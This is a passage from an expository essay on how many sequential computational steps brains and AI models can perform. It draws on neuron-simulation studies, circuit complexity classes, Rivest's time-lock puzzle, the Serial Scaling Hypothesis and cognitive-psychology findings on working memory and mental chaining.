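All these counts treat the work of one neuron as a single step, an assumption Fodor and Pylyshyn had already questioned. A neuron receives most of its inputs on dendrites, thin branches that spread out from the cell body. Inputs close together on a branch can strengthen each other, and a branch can even produce a small spike of its own. If the branches only added up signals, one neuron would be roughly equivalent to one unit in an artificial network.

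Beniaguev and colleagues measured this complexity by asking how large an artificial network has to be to imitate one neuron. They fed random patterns of input to a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron, from rat cortex, and trained networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when it would fire. Imitating this simulation took a network with seven layers of 128 units each, while a single unit was enough to imitate the simple model that adds and leaks. *In the Spotlight*, a summary from the researchers' own institute, ELSC, puts the equivalent of one cortical neuron at 600 to 900 artificial units.

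Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, channels at the synapse that pass much more current when nearby inputs have already raised the voltage. They let a branch respond strongly to several inputs close together and weakly to the same inputs spread across the cell.

The seven layers describe one network that successfully imitated a neuron, and a different kind of network might need fewer. The researchers searched through many designs in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, and none worked well. Their seven-layer network used a different design suited to patterns in time. The number of layers therefore depends on the kind of network as well as on the neuron, so multiplying seven layers by a hundred neural steps doesn't establish that the brain does the equivalent of 700 layers in half a second.

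NMDA currents are also slow, combining inputs over tens of milliseconds. A neuron that takes 30 milliseconds to use them fully can't also pass on a signal every 5 milliseconds. In rapid vision, where successive stages are only 10 to 15 milliseconds apart, a neuron may have to fire before these currents have had much effect. The brain could still use quick, simple steps for a first impression and slower, richer ones afterward, but it probably can't fit a hundred of the richer steps into half a second.

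Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel (2023), in *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, found that a much shallower network may be enough. They simulated a pyramidal cell from the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, and gave it the kind of input it might receive as an animal runs around a circular track. A two-layer model explained 96 percent of the variation in the cell's voltage when it was not firing, and deeper networks did no better. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel showed in 2003 that imitating a pyramidal neuron takes at least two layers, one for its branches and one for the cell body.

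The two-layer model poorly captured the brief jumps in voltage that follow a spike in one of the branches. These jumps are small but strongly affect when the cell fires. Models with more layers still explained less than 70 percent of the variation. Giving each unit a memory of its recent activity helped more, making the predictions more than twice as good. So a real neuron may differ from an artificial unit more in how its response changes over time than in its depth.

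Kim and colleagues also found a weakness in the kind of score Beniaguev and colleagues used to judge their predictions. A neuron is silent in most milliseconds, so a model can score very well mainly by predicting silence. In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, this score did not distinguish predictions made with the branch spikes from those made without them, although other measures showed a clear difference. That makes it harder to tell how closely the seven-layer network captured the timing of individual spikes. But the two studies simulated different cells with different inputs, so a neuron in the cortex could still need more depth than one in the hippocampus.

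One step by a neuron can replace two steps in a network of simpler units. A standard example is "exclusive or", where the answer is yes only if exactly one of two inputs is on. A single unit that adds its inputs and compares the total with a threshold can't do this, because if either input alone pushes the total past the threshold, both together push it further past. A network of such units needs two layers. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes experiments in which single dendrites could solve the problem, because their spikes were largest when the input was just strong enough to trigger them and shrank when it was stronger.

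### A range for half a second

At the pace seen in rapid vision, about 35 to 50 neural steps fit into half a second. If each cortical stage contains two neurons in a row, as the layers of the visual cortex suggest, the number rises to roughly 65 to 100. A reasonable range is therefore 35 to 100, with Feldman's figure at the upper end. A chain of close neighbors with perfectly timed inputs might be faster, but the vision experiments provide no evidence that the brain can sustain that pace across many areas.

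The largest uncertainty is how much each neuron contributes. If each of fifty neural steps were worth two layers of an artificial network, the total would be back to a hundred layers. If each were worth seven, the total would be 350, provided that neurons could do that much computation in a 10-millisecond step. The simulations of single cells show what a neuron can compute, but ELSC leaves open how much of that ability the brain uses.

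## What a hundred parallel steps can compute

The 35 to 100 neural steps that fit into half a second are plenty for some tasks and far too few for others. Complexity theorists, who study how much time, memory and hardware problems require, classify tasks this way, by how deep a circuit each one needs.

### Circuits as a model of parallel time

A circuit consists of gates and the wires between them, with no loops. Once its inputs arrive, each gate does one simple operation and passes on the result. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that if every gate has its own processor, the running time is proportional to the circuit's depth. The total work is the number of gates.

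A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so one that adds 1,024 numbers cannot add 2,000. Theorists therefore study a family of circuits, one for each input size *n*, and ask how quickly depth and the number of gates grow with *n*. They usually call a family feasible if the number of gates is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Exponential growth is much faster. At *n* = 100, *n*³ is a million, while 2^*n* has 31 digits.

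This is a lenient standard for a brain. A theorist would call a method efficient even if it needed a unit for every pair of a million inputs, but Feldman and colleagues ruled out such a method because the brain has too few neurons.

### Threshold gates and constant depth

A threshold gate adds up any number of inputs, which may be weighted differently, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a set level. It is a crude model of a neuron, so circuits of threshold gates resemble the brain more closely than circuits of two-input gates do.

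The extra inputs greatly reduce the depth needed. Suppose each unit could add 10,000 inputs and pass on the exact total. One level of units would cover 10,000 items, two levels 100 million, and three levels a trillion. Three steps would therefore be enough to add up 10^11 items, one for each neuron in the brain, whereas two-input gates would need 37. Real neurons cannot pass on totals that precisely, but even 37 steps fit into half a second at the faster estimates.

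Some problems can be solved with the same number of levels however long the input is. A problem belongs to the class TC0 if threshold circuits can solve it this way with only polynomially many gates. One example is deciding whether an odd number of *n* switches are on, which takes two levels for any *n*. The first gate on the first level turns on if at least one switch is on, the second if at least two are, and so on up to *n*. A gate on the second level adds their outputs with alternating signs. If five switches are on, the first five gates turn on and the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If four are on, the sum is 0. A single forward pass of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, also stays within TC0.

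Sorting is also in TC0, although most people would sort a list one item at a time. A circuit can compare every pair of items at once, then count how many items are smaller than each one, doing this for all items simultaneously. An item's place in the order is one more than its count. For a list of 1,000 different numbers, this method takes 499,500 comparisons but only a handful of levels.

### Logarithmic depth and pointer doubling

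In a shell game with five cups, a ball sits under one of them while someone shuffles the cups 1,024 times. Following the ball takes 1,024 steps, but a computer with a record of all the moves can find it in ten rounds. Two shuffles in a row have the same effect as one combined shuffle, so the computer can combine all the shuffles in pairs, in parallel. The first round leaves 512 shuffles, the second leaves 256, and the tenth leaves a single shuffle that shows where the ball went. For *n* shuffles, this method takes log2 *n* rounds, and theorists believe that no threshold circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can solve the problem for every *n*.

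The method works because there are only 120 ways to rearrange five cups, so the combined effect of a thousand shuffles takes no more space to record than a single shuffle.

The method that let people in a queue find out who was last is called pointer doubling, or pointer jumping, and it works on any chain of known links. If every square in a board game has an arrow to another square, a computer can work out where each square leads after two moves, then four, then eight. A chain of length *T* takes about log2 *T* rounds, so a million moves take about 20. A hundred rounds would cover 2^100 moves, or about 10^30.

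However, the computer has to do this for every square, even if only one path matters. That is practical for a board with a thousand squares. But if each square is a possible state of a computer's memory, a hundred bits of memory give 2^100 squares. Pointer doubling can therefore shorten a very long walk only if the number of possible states is small enough.

### NC and the reach of a hundred steps

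The class NC contains the problems that circuits can solve with polynomially many gates and a depth that grows no faster than some fixed power of log *n*. One example is finding which stations in a rail network a passenger can reach from each station. A table with a row and a column for each station shows which trips take at most one ride. A circuit can use it to find which trips take at most two rides, by checking every possible station in between, then which take at most four, and so on.

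With 1,024 stations, each round takes one level of AND gates to check whether both halves of a trip exist through each possible intermediate station, and ten levels of two-input OR gates to check whether any of those stations works. Ten rounds take 110 levels, just over a hundred steps. Idealized neurons with 10,000 inputs would need only two levels per round.

The number of units is a bigger problem than the number of steps, because each round checks *n*³ combinations of a start, a midpoint and an end. Even if every round reused the same units, a brain with 10^11 neurons as its units could handle a network of only about 4,600 stations, which would take just 26 of the hundred steps.

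The following table shows how many steps various methods take, and the largest input each can handle in a hundred.

| How the number of steps grows | Steps for *n* = 1,024 | Steps for *n* = 1,048,576 | Largest *n* in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| log2 *n* | 10 | 20 | About 10^30 |
| (log2 *n*)² | 100 | 400 | 1,024 |
| (log2 *n*)³ | 1,000 | 8,000 | 24 |
| Square root of *n* | 32 | 1,024 | 10,000 |
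| *n* | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 100 |

Complexity classes describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they can't be used to determine whether a particular task fits into half a second. For example, a method that takes (log2 *n*)³ steps meets the standard for NC, while one whose steps grow with the square root of *n* does not, yet for a million inputs the square-root method is about eight times faster. Even a problem with no parallel shortcut can still fit if it takes only fifty steps.

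It can also take decades to find out whether a problem is in NC. One example is matching *n* job seekers with *n* employers, who each have one job, so that everyone gets a job they can do. For 20 people there are more than 10^18 possible pairings, but ordinary computers have long been able to find one that works without trying them all. Parallel methods that rely on random choices have existed since the 1980s. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Bipartite matching is in NC!* that five researchers showed in June 2026 how to solve the problem in parallel without random choices.

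### P-completeness

P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps. It includes everything in NC, because one processor can do the work of many by doing each part in turn. Theorists believe P also contains problems outside NC. The P-complete problems are the best candidates, because a fast parallel method for any one of them would yield a fast parallel method for every problem in P.

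The standard example, as Liu and colleagues explain, is the circuit value problem, which is to find a circuit's output given its plan and inputs. Working through the gates in order is easy, but a circuit with a thousand gates may be nearly a thousand levels deep. The problem is P-complete because circuits can represent any computer program. The contents of a computer's memory at each moment depend in a simple, fixed way on the contents a moment earlier, so a program's whole run can be written as a circuit with a layer for each moment. Anyone who could evaluate all circuits quickly in parallel could therefore also use parallel processing to quickly compute the result of any program that runs in polynomial time.

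Liu and colleagues infer too much from this when they offer the rule of thumb that a problem is probably inherently serial if it looks like a long chain in which each step depends on the one before. The shell game and keeping a running total both look like that, but both have shortcuts. A long chain is a reason to look for a shortcut, and only a proof of P-completeness is good evidence that there isn't one.

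Cellular automata show how hard it is to tell by looking at a process whether it can be computed in few parallel steps. They are rows of cells, each on or off, that all update together by a fixed rule. In Rule 110, a cell that is off copies its right-hand neighbor, and a cell that is on stays on unless both neighbors are on. With a suitable starting row, this simple rule can imitate any computer program, and predicting a given cell after *n* updates is P-complete.

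Rule 90 has a shortcut, although it looks just as serial. A cell turns on if exactly one of its two neighbors was on, and otherwise turns off. It follows that a cell's state after 512 updates depends in the same way on only the two cells 512 places to its left and right in the starting row. The same holds for every power of two, so a thousand updates take only six jumps, of 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8.

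Physical systems can be as hard to simulate as Rule 110. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli showed in 1982 that billiard balls bouncing off one another and off walls can carry out any computation. Liu and colleagues conclude that an accurate simulation of arbitrary moving bodies has to go step by step. They add that a program can easily predict the next frame of a video if it has kept track of every object, but if it has lost track of a ball that rolled behind a wall, it has to replay all the collisions since the ball was last visible.

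Planning can also be inherently serial, at least when it involves chance. In a Markov decision process, an agent chooses an action in each situation, chance helps determine the next situation, and some situations bring rewards. The goal is to find the plan with the highest expected total reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 proof by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis that finding such a plan is P-complete. The usual method works backward from the last move, and each stage can be computed only after the one that follows it.

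The problem is much easier to divide without chance. The best route of 1,000 moves between two situations consists of two 500-move routes that meet at some situation in between, so a computer can build it from shorter routes, doubling their length at each step. This method fails when chance is involved, because the agent may end the first half in many different situations, and the best way to play that half depends on how much each is worth.

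### A puzzle longer than a lifetime

Ron Rivest's time-lock puzzle is an example of a long chain, in which the solver repeatedly squares a number and takes the remainder. numberworld's *LCS35 Challenge* (2018) gives the number of squarings as 79,685,186,856,218, or about 8 × 10^13. The modulus, the number the solver divides by each time, has 2,048 binary digits, or about 617 decimal digits.

An 80-year life lasts about 2.5 billion seconds. That allows roughly 5 × 10^11 sequential neural steps at 5 milliseconds each, or half as many at 10 milliseconds. Even if a brain could do each squaring in a single 5-millisecond step and never slept, the puzzle would take about 158 lifetimes. Bernard Fabrot's desktop computer did roughly 5 × 10^11 squarings, one for each 5-millisecond step in a lifetime, in a little over eight days.

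Assuming one step per squaring is far too generous. A person would need almost a week to square a 617-digit number by hand and find the remainder, even if they multiplied one pair of digits every second. At that rate, they could do about 4,000 squarings in 80 years.

Pointer doubling does not help with the puzzle, because the chain could pass through any of more than 10^616 remainders and nobody can make a table that large. Rivest could take a shortcut when he set the puzzle, because he made the modulus by multiplying two large primes. Anyone who knows those primes can use Euler's theorem to replace the enormous exponent with one of at most 2,048 binary digits. Computing the answer then takes about 2,100 squarings instead of 80 trillion.

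Nobody has found a comparable shortcut that works without the primes, but nobody has proved that none exists. A proof would be easy if the solver only multiplied and never took remainders. One multiplication can at most double the highest power of the starting number, so computing the result of *t* squarings would require a chain of *t* multiplications. Taking remainders keeps the numbers manageable, but it also makes shortcuts possible. The puzzle also isn't known to be P-complete, so its difficulty rests on a separate assumption from Rule 110's.

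Rivest had expected the puzzle to last about 15 years longer than it did. According to MIT CSAIL, he explained that the 80 trillion squarings still had to be done, but the resources needed for each one had been "reduced by much more than I predicted". Faster sequential hardware and better ways to square a number sped up each step in the chain.

### Trading depth for width

Enough hardware can shorten even an inherently serial computation. In Rule 110, a cell's state ten updates from now depends only on the current states of the 21 cells centered on it. A table covering all 2^21 possible patterns, about two million, would give that state in one lookup, so a thousand updates would take a hundred lookups. This would fit Feldman's limit if each lookup took one step, although every cell computed in parallel would need access to the table.

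Skipping many more updates at a time is impractical, because each extra update skipped multiplies the size of the table by four. Skipping 20 takes a table with about two trillion entries, more than twenty times the number of neurons in the brain, and skipping 100 takes about 10^60. Theorists call this an exponential tradeoff of depth for width, and it is why their definitions limit the number of gates.

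Another way to use extra hardware to save time is to guess the whole chain of steps and check them all at once. Given a grid that supposedly shows a thousand updates of Rule 110, processors could check every cell against the three above it in a few steps. But almost every guess would be wrong. Liu and colleagues make the same point about simulating an agent's future, where the expected number of guesses grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

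Neural networks can also exchange depth for width. A well-known theorem holds that a three-layer network can approximate any continuous function if it is wide enough. Liu and colleagues argue that a shallow network for an inherently serial problem would need exponentially many weights (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) and exponentially many training examples. This is convincing if the network has to be right about every possible input, but one that only has to handle the inputs that come up in practice may need far fewer of both.

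### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

According to Liu and colleagues' Serial Scaling Hypothesis, many important machine learning problems require more serial computation, and more parallel computation alone will not be enough. They define a problem as parallel if it belongs to the class TC, and as inherently serial otherwise. TC contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve with polynomially many gates and a depth of at most some fixed power of log *n*. It is the same class as NC, because a shallow tree of two-input gates can replace each threshold gate.

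They apply the definition to common types of AI model by asking whether a model's longest chain of dependent steps can grow with the size of the problem. A 96-layer network is deeper than a 48-layer one, but each network's depth is fixed once it is built.

| Type of model | Effective serial depth as problems grow | Can it solve inherently serial problems? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain feedforward network, in which data pass through each layer once | Fixed | No |
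| Transformer, in one forward pass | Fixed | No |
| State-space model such as Mamba, in one forward pass | Fixed | No |
| Recurrent network, which reads its input piece by piece and updates a memory | Grows | Yes |
| Network that repeats its layers | Grows with the repeats | Yes |
| Transformer with chain of thought | Grows with the text it writes | Yes |
| Diffusion model built on a constant-depth network | Fixed | No |

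The last row covers diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator. Liu and colleagues prove that if the underlying network is in TC0 and the output has a fixed size, the whole model stays in TC0 even with infinitely many steps. This is surprising because the process looks serial. The model starts from random noise and cleans it up in steps, often hundreds, and each step uses the result of the one before.

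Their proof builds on an earlier result that the error of such a model shrinks in proportion to 1/*T* as the number of steps *T* grows. A fixed number of steps therefore gets close enough to the final answer, and a fixed number of passes through a constant-depth network still has constant depth. As practical evidence, Liu and colleagues cite a language model of this type that did about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024. But the theorem assumes a well-trained network, and it may fail if the output grows with the problem.

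In a second theorem, Liu and colleagues construct Markov decision processes in which carrying out even an approximately optimal plan is inherently serial, so working out the right next action is as hard as the planning. They designed these processes for the proof, and real tasks such as driving a car or running a business may not have the same structure.

The hypothesis has weaker support for mathematical questions. Liu and colleagues observe that a grade-school word problem can be drawn as a network of arithmetic operations, which resembles the arithmetic version of the circuit value problem. That version is P-complete in general, but special cases of a hard problem can be easy. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that any polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications has an equivalent of depth about (log *n*)², provided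 that the highest power in the formula it computes also stays polynomial. Grade-school word problems rarely involve enough multiplication to break that condition. They are also short, so how fast the required depth grows with their length hardly matters.

Liu and colleagues also cite experiments on controlling a simulated humanoid robot, in which a network with eight layers of 256 units did better than one with four layers of 4,096. This is decent evidence that depth helps a network learn, but we can't infer much from it about tasks whose required depth keeps growing, because it only compares four layers with eight.

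Liu and colleagues acknowledge that particular cases and approximate answers may need fewer successive steps. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't always reduce the number, though, because some P-complete problems remain P-complete even when an approximation is enough. For problems harder than those in P, the total amount of work may be a bigger obstacle than the number of successive steps.

The distinction also depends on the unproved assumption that some problems in P are not in TC. If every problem in P were in TC, none would be inherently serial by this definition. Most theorists think this very unlikely, but as of early December 2026 nobody had ruled it out.

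AI systems have recently settled several old questions about circuits, so the assumption may eventually be settled too. In November 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, which means that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications can compute certain formulas. But Fortnow writes that the proof provides no technique for separating traditional classes such as P and NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The same month, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) used an OpenAI proof to show that an ordinary circuit needs slightly more than a linear number of gates to check a list for repeated items. That bound is far too weak to show that a problem lies outside TC, which would require ruling out every shallow circuit of any polynomial size.

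Complexity theorists disagree about how soon such proofs will come. Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), does not expect to see a proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime "by man or machine". Scott Aaronson, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), says the recent results have made him feel that such a proof "is not far". A proof that P ≠ NP would still leave the question about serial problems open, because TC lies inside P and the proof would not show that the two differ.

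A widely held assumption can turn out to be false without changing what computers can do in practice. Many results in the field relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that certain logic puzzles take exponentially long to solve in the worst case, until an OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm tries every possibility unless a puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables, far more than any computer could store. The assumption behind the Serial Scaling Hypothesis could fail in the same way. If the shallow circuits for Rule 110 needed *n*^1000 gates, they would count as polynomial but be far too large to build, so anyone who wanted to know the thousandth row would still have to compute it more or less row by row.

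## How people chain mental steps over minutes and hours

Multiplying 47 by 36 without paper takes most people several seconds. They might work out 40 times 36, which is 1,440, and remember it while working out 7 times 36, which is 252, then add the two. The addition cannot begin until both products are ready. Ten seconds is enough time for 1,000 to 2,000 neural steps at 5 to 10 milliseconds each, and the last of them depend on results from the first few hundred. So the brain can perform well over a hundred steps in sequence, and how many it can perform depends on how well it retains intermediate results.

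### Loops, working memory and attention

Recurrent connections, which let the brain reuse the same cells for the next stage of a task, can also preserve information. If the neurons in a group excite one another strongly enough, the group keeps firing after its input has stopped, and other neurons can respond to that activity later. This sustained firing is one basis of working memory, the ability to keep a little information, such as the 1,440 in the multiplication, ready for use.

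The brain also has to select the next operation. *The human Turing machine* (Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues, 2011) explains this with "productions", rules that pair a condition with an action. For example, if someone wants to add two digits and has both in mind, the action might be to retrieve the sum from long-term memory. Several productions may fit the situation at once. In this account, each has its own group of neurons, which suppresses the competing groups and becomes more active as evidence for its production builds up. The first group to reach a threshold triggers its action, which may move a hand, shift attention or put a new result into working memory. The new contents of working memory then favor a different production, and the cycle starts again.

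Each cycle takes about 100 to 250 milliseconds. Large numbers of neurons work in parallel during that time, but only one production wins.

The threshold also keeps small errors from building up. John von Neumann asked in 1958 how a brain made of imprecise parts could perform a long calculation without noise ruining the result. If each of a hundred steps added an independent random error of 1 percent, the typical error at the end would be about 10 percent. But a production is either selected or not, so an error carries over to the next cycle only if it is large enough to select the wrong production.

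Zylberberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which monkeys chained two mental operations. Keeping their eyes on a point, the monkeys mentally traced a curve from it to a red or green marker, then searched for a larger disc of the same color. They couldn't begin the search until they knew the marker's color. Neurons in the primary visual cortex started responding to the picture after 41 milliseconds. By 192 milliseconds, activity had increased for the traced curve and its marker, and at about 435 milliseconds it began to rise for the matching disc. The second operation therefore took about 240 milliseconds, enough for 24 to 48 neural steps.

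*The Brain's Router* (Zylberberg, Fernández Slezak and colleagues, 2010) describes a simulated network that could select operations in this way, using groups of 80 to 640 model neurons. Some groups stored the instructions for the current task, and a "router" connected sights and sounds to responses according to those instructions. The simulation reproduced the response times of people doing two tasks in quick succession, which supports the idea that neurons can run such a cycle. However, the network had only two tasks to choose from, and the paper does not examine how a brain could store the thousands of procedures that an adult knows.

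### How long a mental operation takes

ACT-R, a widely used program for simulating human thought, uses a shorter cycle. John Anderson at Carnegie Mellon University was its main developer, according to *Neural Correlates of Workload Transition in Multitasking*. Each production normally takes 50 milliseconds to fire. This figure is a setting that makes the simulations fit human response times, not a direct measurement. The next production often has to wait for a memory to arrive or for the eyes to move, and Zylberberg and colleagues put the average interval between productions at 200 milliseconds.

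Some simpler processes seem to be faster. Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, had people memorize up to six digits and then decide as quickly as possible whether a test digit was among them. Each additional digit in memory slowed the response by about 33 to 40 milliseconds, which implied that people were checking 25 to 30 digits a second. The slowdown per digit was the same whether the answer was yes or no. If people had stopped at a match, they would have checked only about half the list on average before answering yes, so Sternberg concluded that they always scanned all of it.

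In *A common short-term memory retrieval rate may describe many cognitive procedures*, Vergauwe and Cowan (2014) compared Sternberg's task with three others and found similar rates. Across the Sternberg experiments they reviewed, each item in memory added 37 milliseconds to the response time on average. In the other tasks, people had to keep items in memory while responding to something else, and each item slowed that response by about 37 to 46 milliseconds. Vergauwe and Cowan suggest that people were briefly refreshing each item to avoid losing it.

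The rate is less constant than this agreement suggests, and it varies with the type of material. When people have to remember the order of the items, each one can add up to 100 milliseconds. When they are pressed to answer quickly, they seem to rely on a sense of familiarity, which they can get for all the items at once, and each item adds less time. A recent experiment with everyday objects, *Working memory load and search efficiency in conventional monitor-based 2D versus 3D*, found times consistent with 40 milliseconds per item, but the increase was strictly linear only in virtual reality.

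| Process | Duration | How many fit into half a second | Neural steps in each, at 5–10 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking one item in memory, Vergauwe and Cowan | 37 ms | 13 | 4 to 7 |
| Firing one production in ACT-R | 50 ms | 10 | 5 to 10 |
| One cycle in *The human Turing machine* | 100–250 ms | 2 to 5 | 10 to 50 |
| One chained operation, *The Brain's Router* | 100–500 ms | 1 to 5 | 10 to 100 |

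Even an easy task can require many of these operations. *A Cognitive Neural Architecture Able to Learn and Communicate through Natural Language* breaks down the task of adding two to each of the digits 6, 3, 9 and 4. The person brings all four digits to mind, turns attention to the 6, retrieves "six plus two equals eight", and says the answer. They then have to bring the digits to mind again before moving on to the 3. The four sums take 16 operations, or 1.6 to 4 seconds at 100 to 250 milliseconds per operation.

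### One decision at a time

Sternberg's task does not demonstrate serial depth in the strict sense, because checking the third digit does not require the result of checking the second. A machine could compare the test digit with all six remembered digits at once, so even if people check them one by one, the task does not require it.

The same is true of two unrelated decisions. In experiments on the psychological refractory period, people respond to two signals that arrive close together, such as a tone and a number. The closer together the signals are, the longer the second response takes, while the first hardly changes. *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance* reports that even pressing a button can delay a second response by half a second or more. At 30 miles an hour, a half-second delay means a driver travels about 7 meters further before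 braking.

The usual explanation divides each task into seeing or hearing the signal, choosing a response and carrying it out. Suppose these stages take 100, 200 and 100 milliseconds, and the second signal arrives 50 milliseconds after the first. Counting from the first signal, the brain has perceived the second signal by 150 milliseconds, but it can't start choosing a response to it until it finishes the first choice at 300. It makes the second choice by 500 and finishes the response at 600. The second task therefore takes 550 milliseconds from its signal instead of the usual 400.

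Sigman and Dehaene (2005), in *Parsing a Cognitive Task*, tested this explanation by having people compare numbers while also judging tones. They separately varied how the number was written, how close it was to the number people compared it with, and how complicated the response was. Perception and movement could overlap with judging the tones, but the comparison, which takes longer when the numbers are close together, could not.

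When people think deliberately, they work much like the single clerk adding 1,024 numbers, even though each step uses a huge parallel brain. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) note that chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, although examining them all at once would be a great advantage. They suggest that the brain evolved to steer an animal that could be in only one place and move in only one direction at a time. Meister told Scientific American that the reason people cannot pursue many thoughts at once is "a deep mystery that almost nothing is known about."

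### Passing a result to the next operation

In *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations*, Sackur and Dehaene (2009) studied a chain in which the order matters. People saw a digit, added or subtracted two, and then judged whether the result was larger or smaller than five. In four experiments, they measured response times, cued people when to respond, and used digits that people did not consciously see.

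The two operations ran roughly in sequence, but the comparison started before the arithmetic had finished, and at first used the wrong number. Someone who sees a 4 and has to add 2 should compare 6 with 5 and answer "larger". But the brain first compares the original 4 with 5, which favors "smaller", and has to overcome that tendency once it has the sum. People could do either operation on a digit they had not consciously seen, but they could not chain the two. Sackur and Dehaene concluded that chaining is slow, effortful and dependent on conscious control.

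The experiments are good evidence that the brain can pass a result from one operation to another, and that it does so less cleanly than a computer program. But they tested chains of only two operations, so they don't directly measure how performance declines over fifty. *A spiking neural architecture for conscious chaining of mental operations* (Chateau-Laurent, Eliasmith and Thill, 2020) reproduced the basic arrangement in a simulation. Information that entered a shared workspace could last and reach whichever processor needed it next, while other information faded quickly and had only local effects.

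### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister measured the pace of human behavior in bits, and estimated it at about 10 bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A fast typist copying a manuscript types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average, which gives 10 bits a second. The researchers told The Transmitter that this means the typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. Identifying one of 1,000 possibilities takes about ten yes-or-no questions.

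Memory and puzzle competitions give similar figures that don't depend on typing speed. A Rubik's cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so memorizing one means taking in 65 bits. One record-holder inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. A champion who memorized a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds took in 226 bits, or nearly 18 per second. By comparison, Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses collect about a billion bits per second.

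The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate of 10 bits per second leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk. Zheng and Meister do leave them out, because they count only differences that matter to the task. In typing, for example, they count which key a person strikes but not how hard. That definition is reasonable, but it means the estimate covers only deliberate choices.

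The figure also depends on what one counts within a task. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites estimates that speech carries about 39 bits per second when measured by its sounds but about 13 when measured by its words. The estimates in Zheng and Meister's survey range from about 5 bits per second for memorizing binary digits to as many as 50 for recognizing objects. They respond to a similar discrepancy by arguing that a factor of ten hardly matters when the information rates of the senses and behavior differ by a factor of a hundred million.

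People might also take in far more than they can report. Zheng and Meister answer this with an experiment in which growing up surrounded by vertical stripes changed the wiring of kittens' visual cortex. Learning that lines are usually within 20 degrees of vertical, rather than at any orientation, takes only about 2 bits. But that is one fact about the kittens' surroundings, so it is weak evidence about how much a brain learns unconsciously in total. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, adds that measurements of behavior don't show whether a faster stream of plans or ideas runs inside the brain.

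The figure of 10 bits per second describes the information going in and out, not the serial depth of the thinking in between, so a low rate is compatible with a very long chain of steps. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and picks one of 32 equally likely moves produces 5 bits, at less than a hundredth of a bit per second. Bernard Fabrot's computer performed 80 trillion squarings in sequence to solve Rivest's puzzle, and produced its 2,048-bit answer at about 0.00002 bits per second.

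### Memory limits and errors

People fill their working memory long before they run out of time. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026), a study of bottlenecks in problem-solving, cites two estimates of working memory's capacity, George Miller's "magical number seven, plus or minus two" (1956) and Nelson Cowan's "magical number 4" (2001).

Small memory capacity limits how much someone can gain by thinking longer. Suppose a person keeps a four-digit number in mind, repeatedly applies the same rule to it and remembers nothing else. There are only 10,000 such numbers, from 0000 to 9999, so the sequence must start repeating within 10,000 steps, after which more time produces nothing new.

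Keeping items in mind also takes time and attention. If people refresh each item at the rate Vergauwe and Cowan found, holding four items adds roughly 150 milliseconds to each operation, which may double the time a short one takes. Items that aren't refreshed fade within about 30 seconds if something else occupies the person's attention. Vergauwe and Cowan suggest that capacity may depend on how many items a person can refresh before the first one fades.

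People can train themselves to get around part of this limit by using long-term memory. The world record for memorizing binary digits in five minutes is 1,467. Competitors typically imagine walking through a familiar neighborhood and placing the items along the route. They can later retrace the walk to find a particular item, but storing information this way is slow and takes a lot of practice.

Errors can end a chain even when memory is sufficient. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, errors are independent, and any uncorrected error ruins the result, the chance of completing *n* steps correctly is

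P = *p*^*n*.

If each step is 99 percent reliable, a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 37 percent of the time (0.99^100), and a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts.

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically never | 6 to 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
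| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Making each step ten times more reliable allows a chain about ten times as long. One way to do this is to check each step by doing it twice and starting it again whenever the two answers differ. A mistake then gets through only when both attempts are wrong in the same way. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of error, that happens at most about once in 10,000 steps, so a chain of 100 steps succeeds at least about 99 percent of the time, with little more than twice the work.

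Human errors are often not independent, though. Someone who thinks that 7 times 8 is 54 will probably think so again a moment later. It is safer to check with a different method, such as dividing the answer by one of the original numbers to see whether it gives the other. But someone working entirely in their head has usually forgotten the intermediate results by then, so they cannot find where the mistake happened without starting over.

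### Pen and paper

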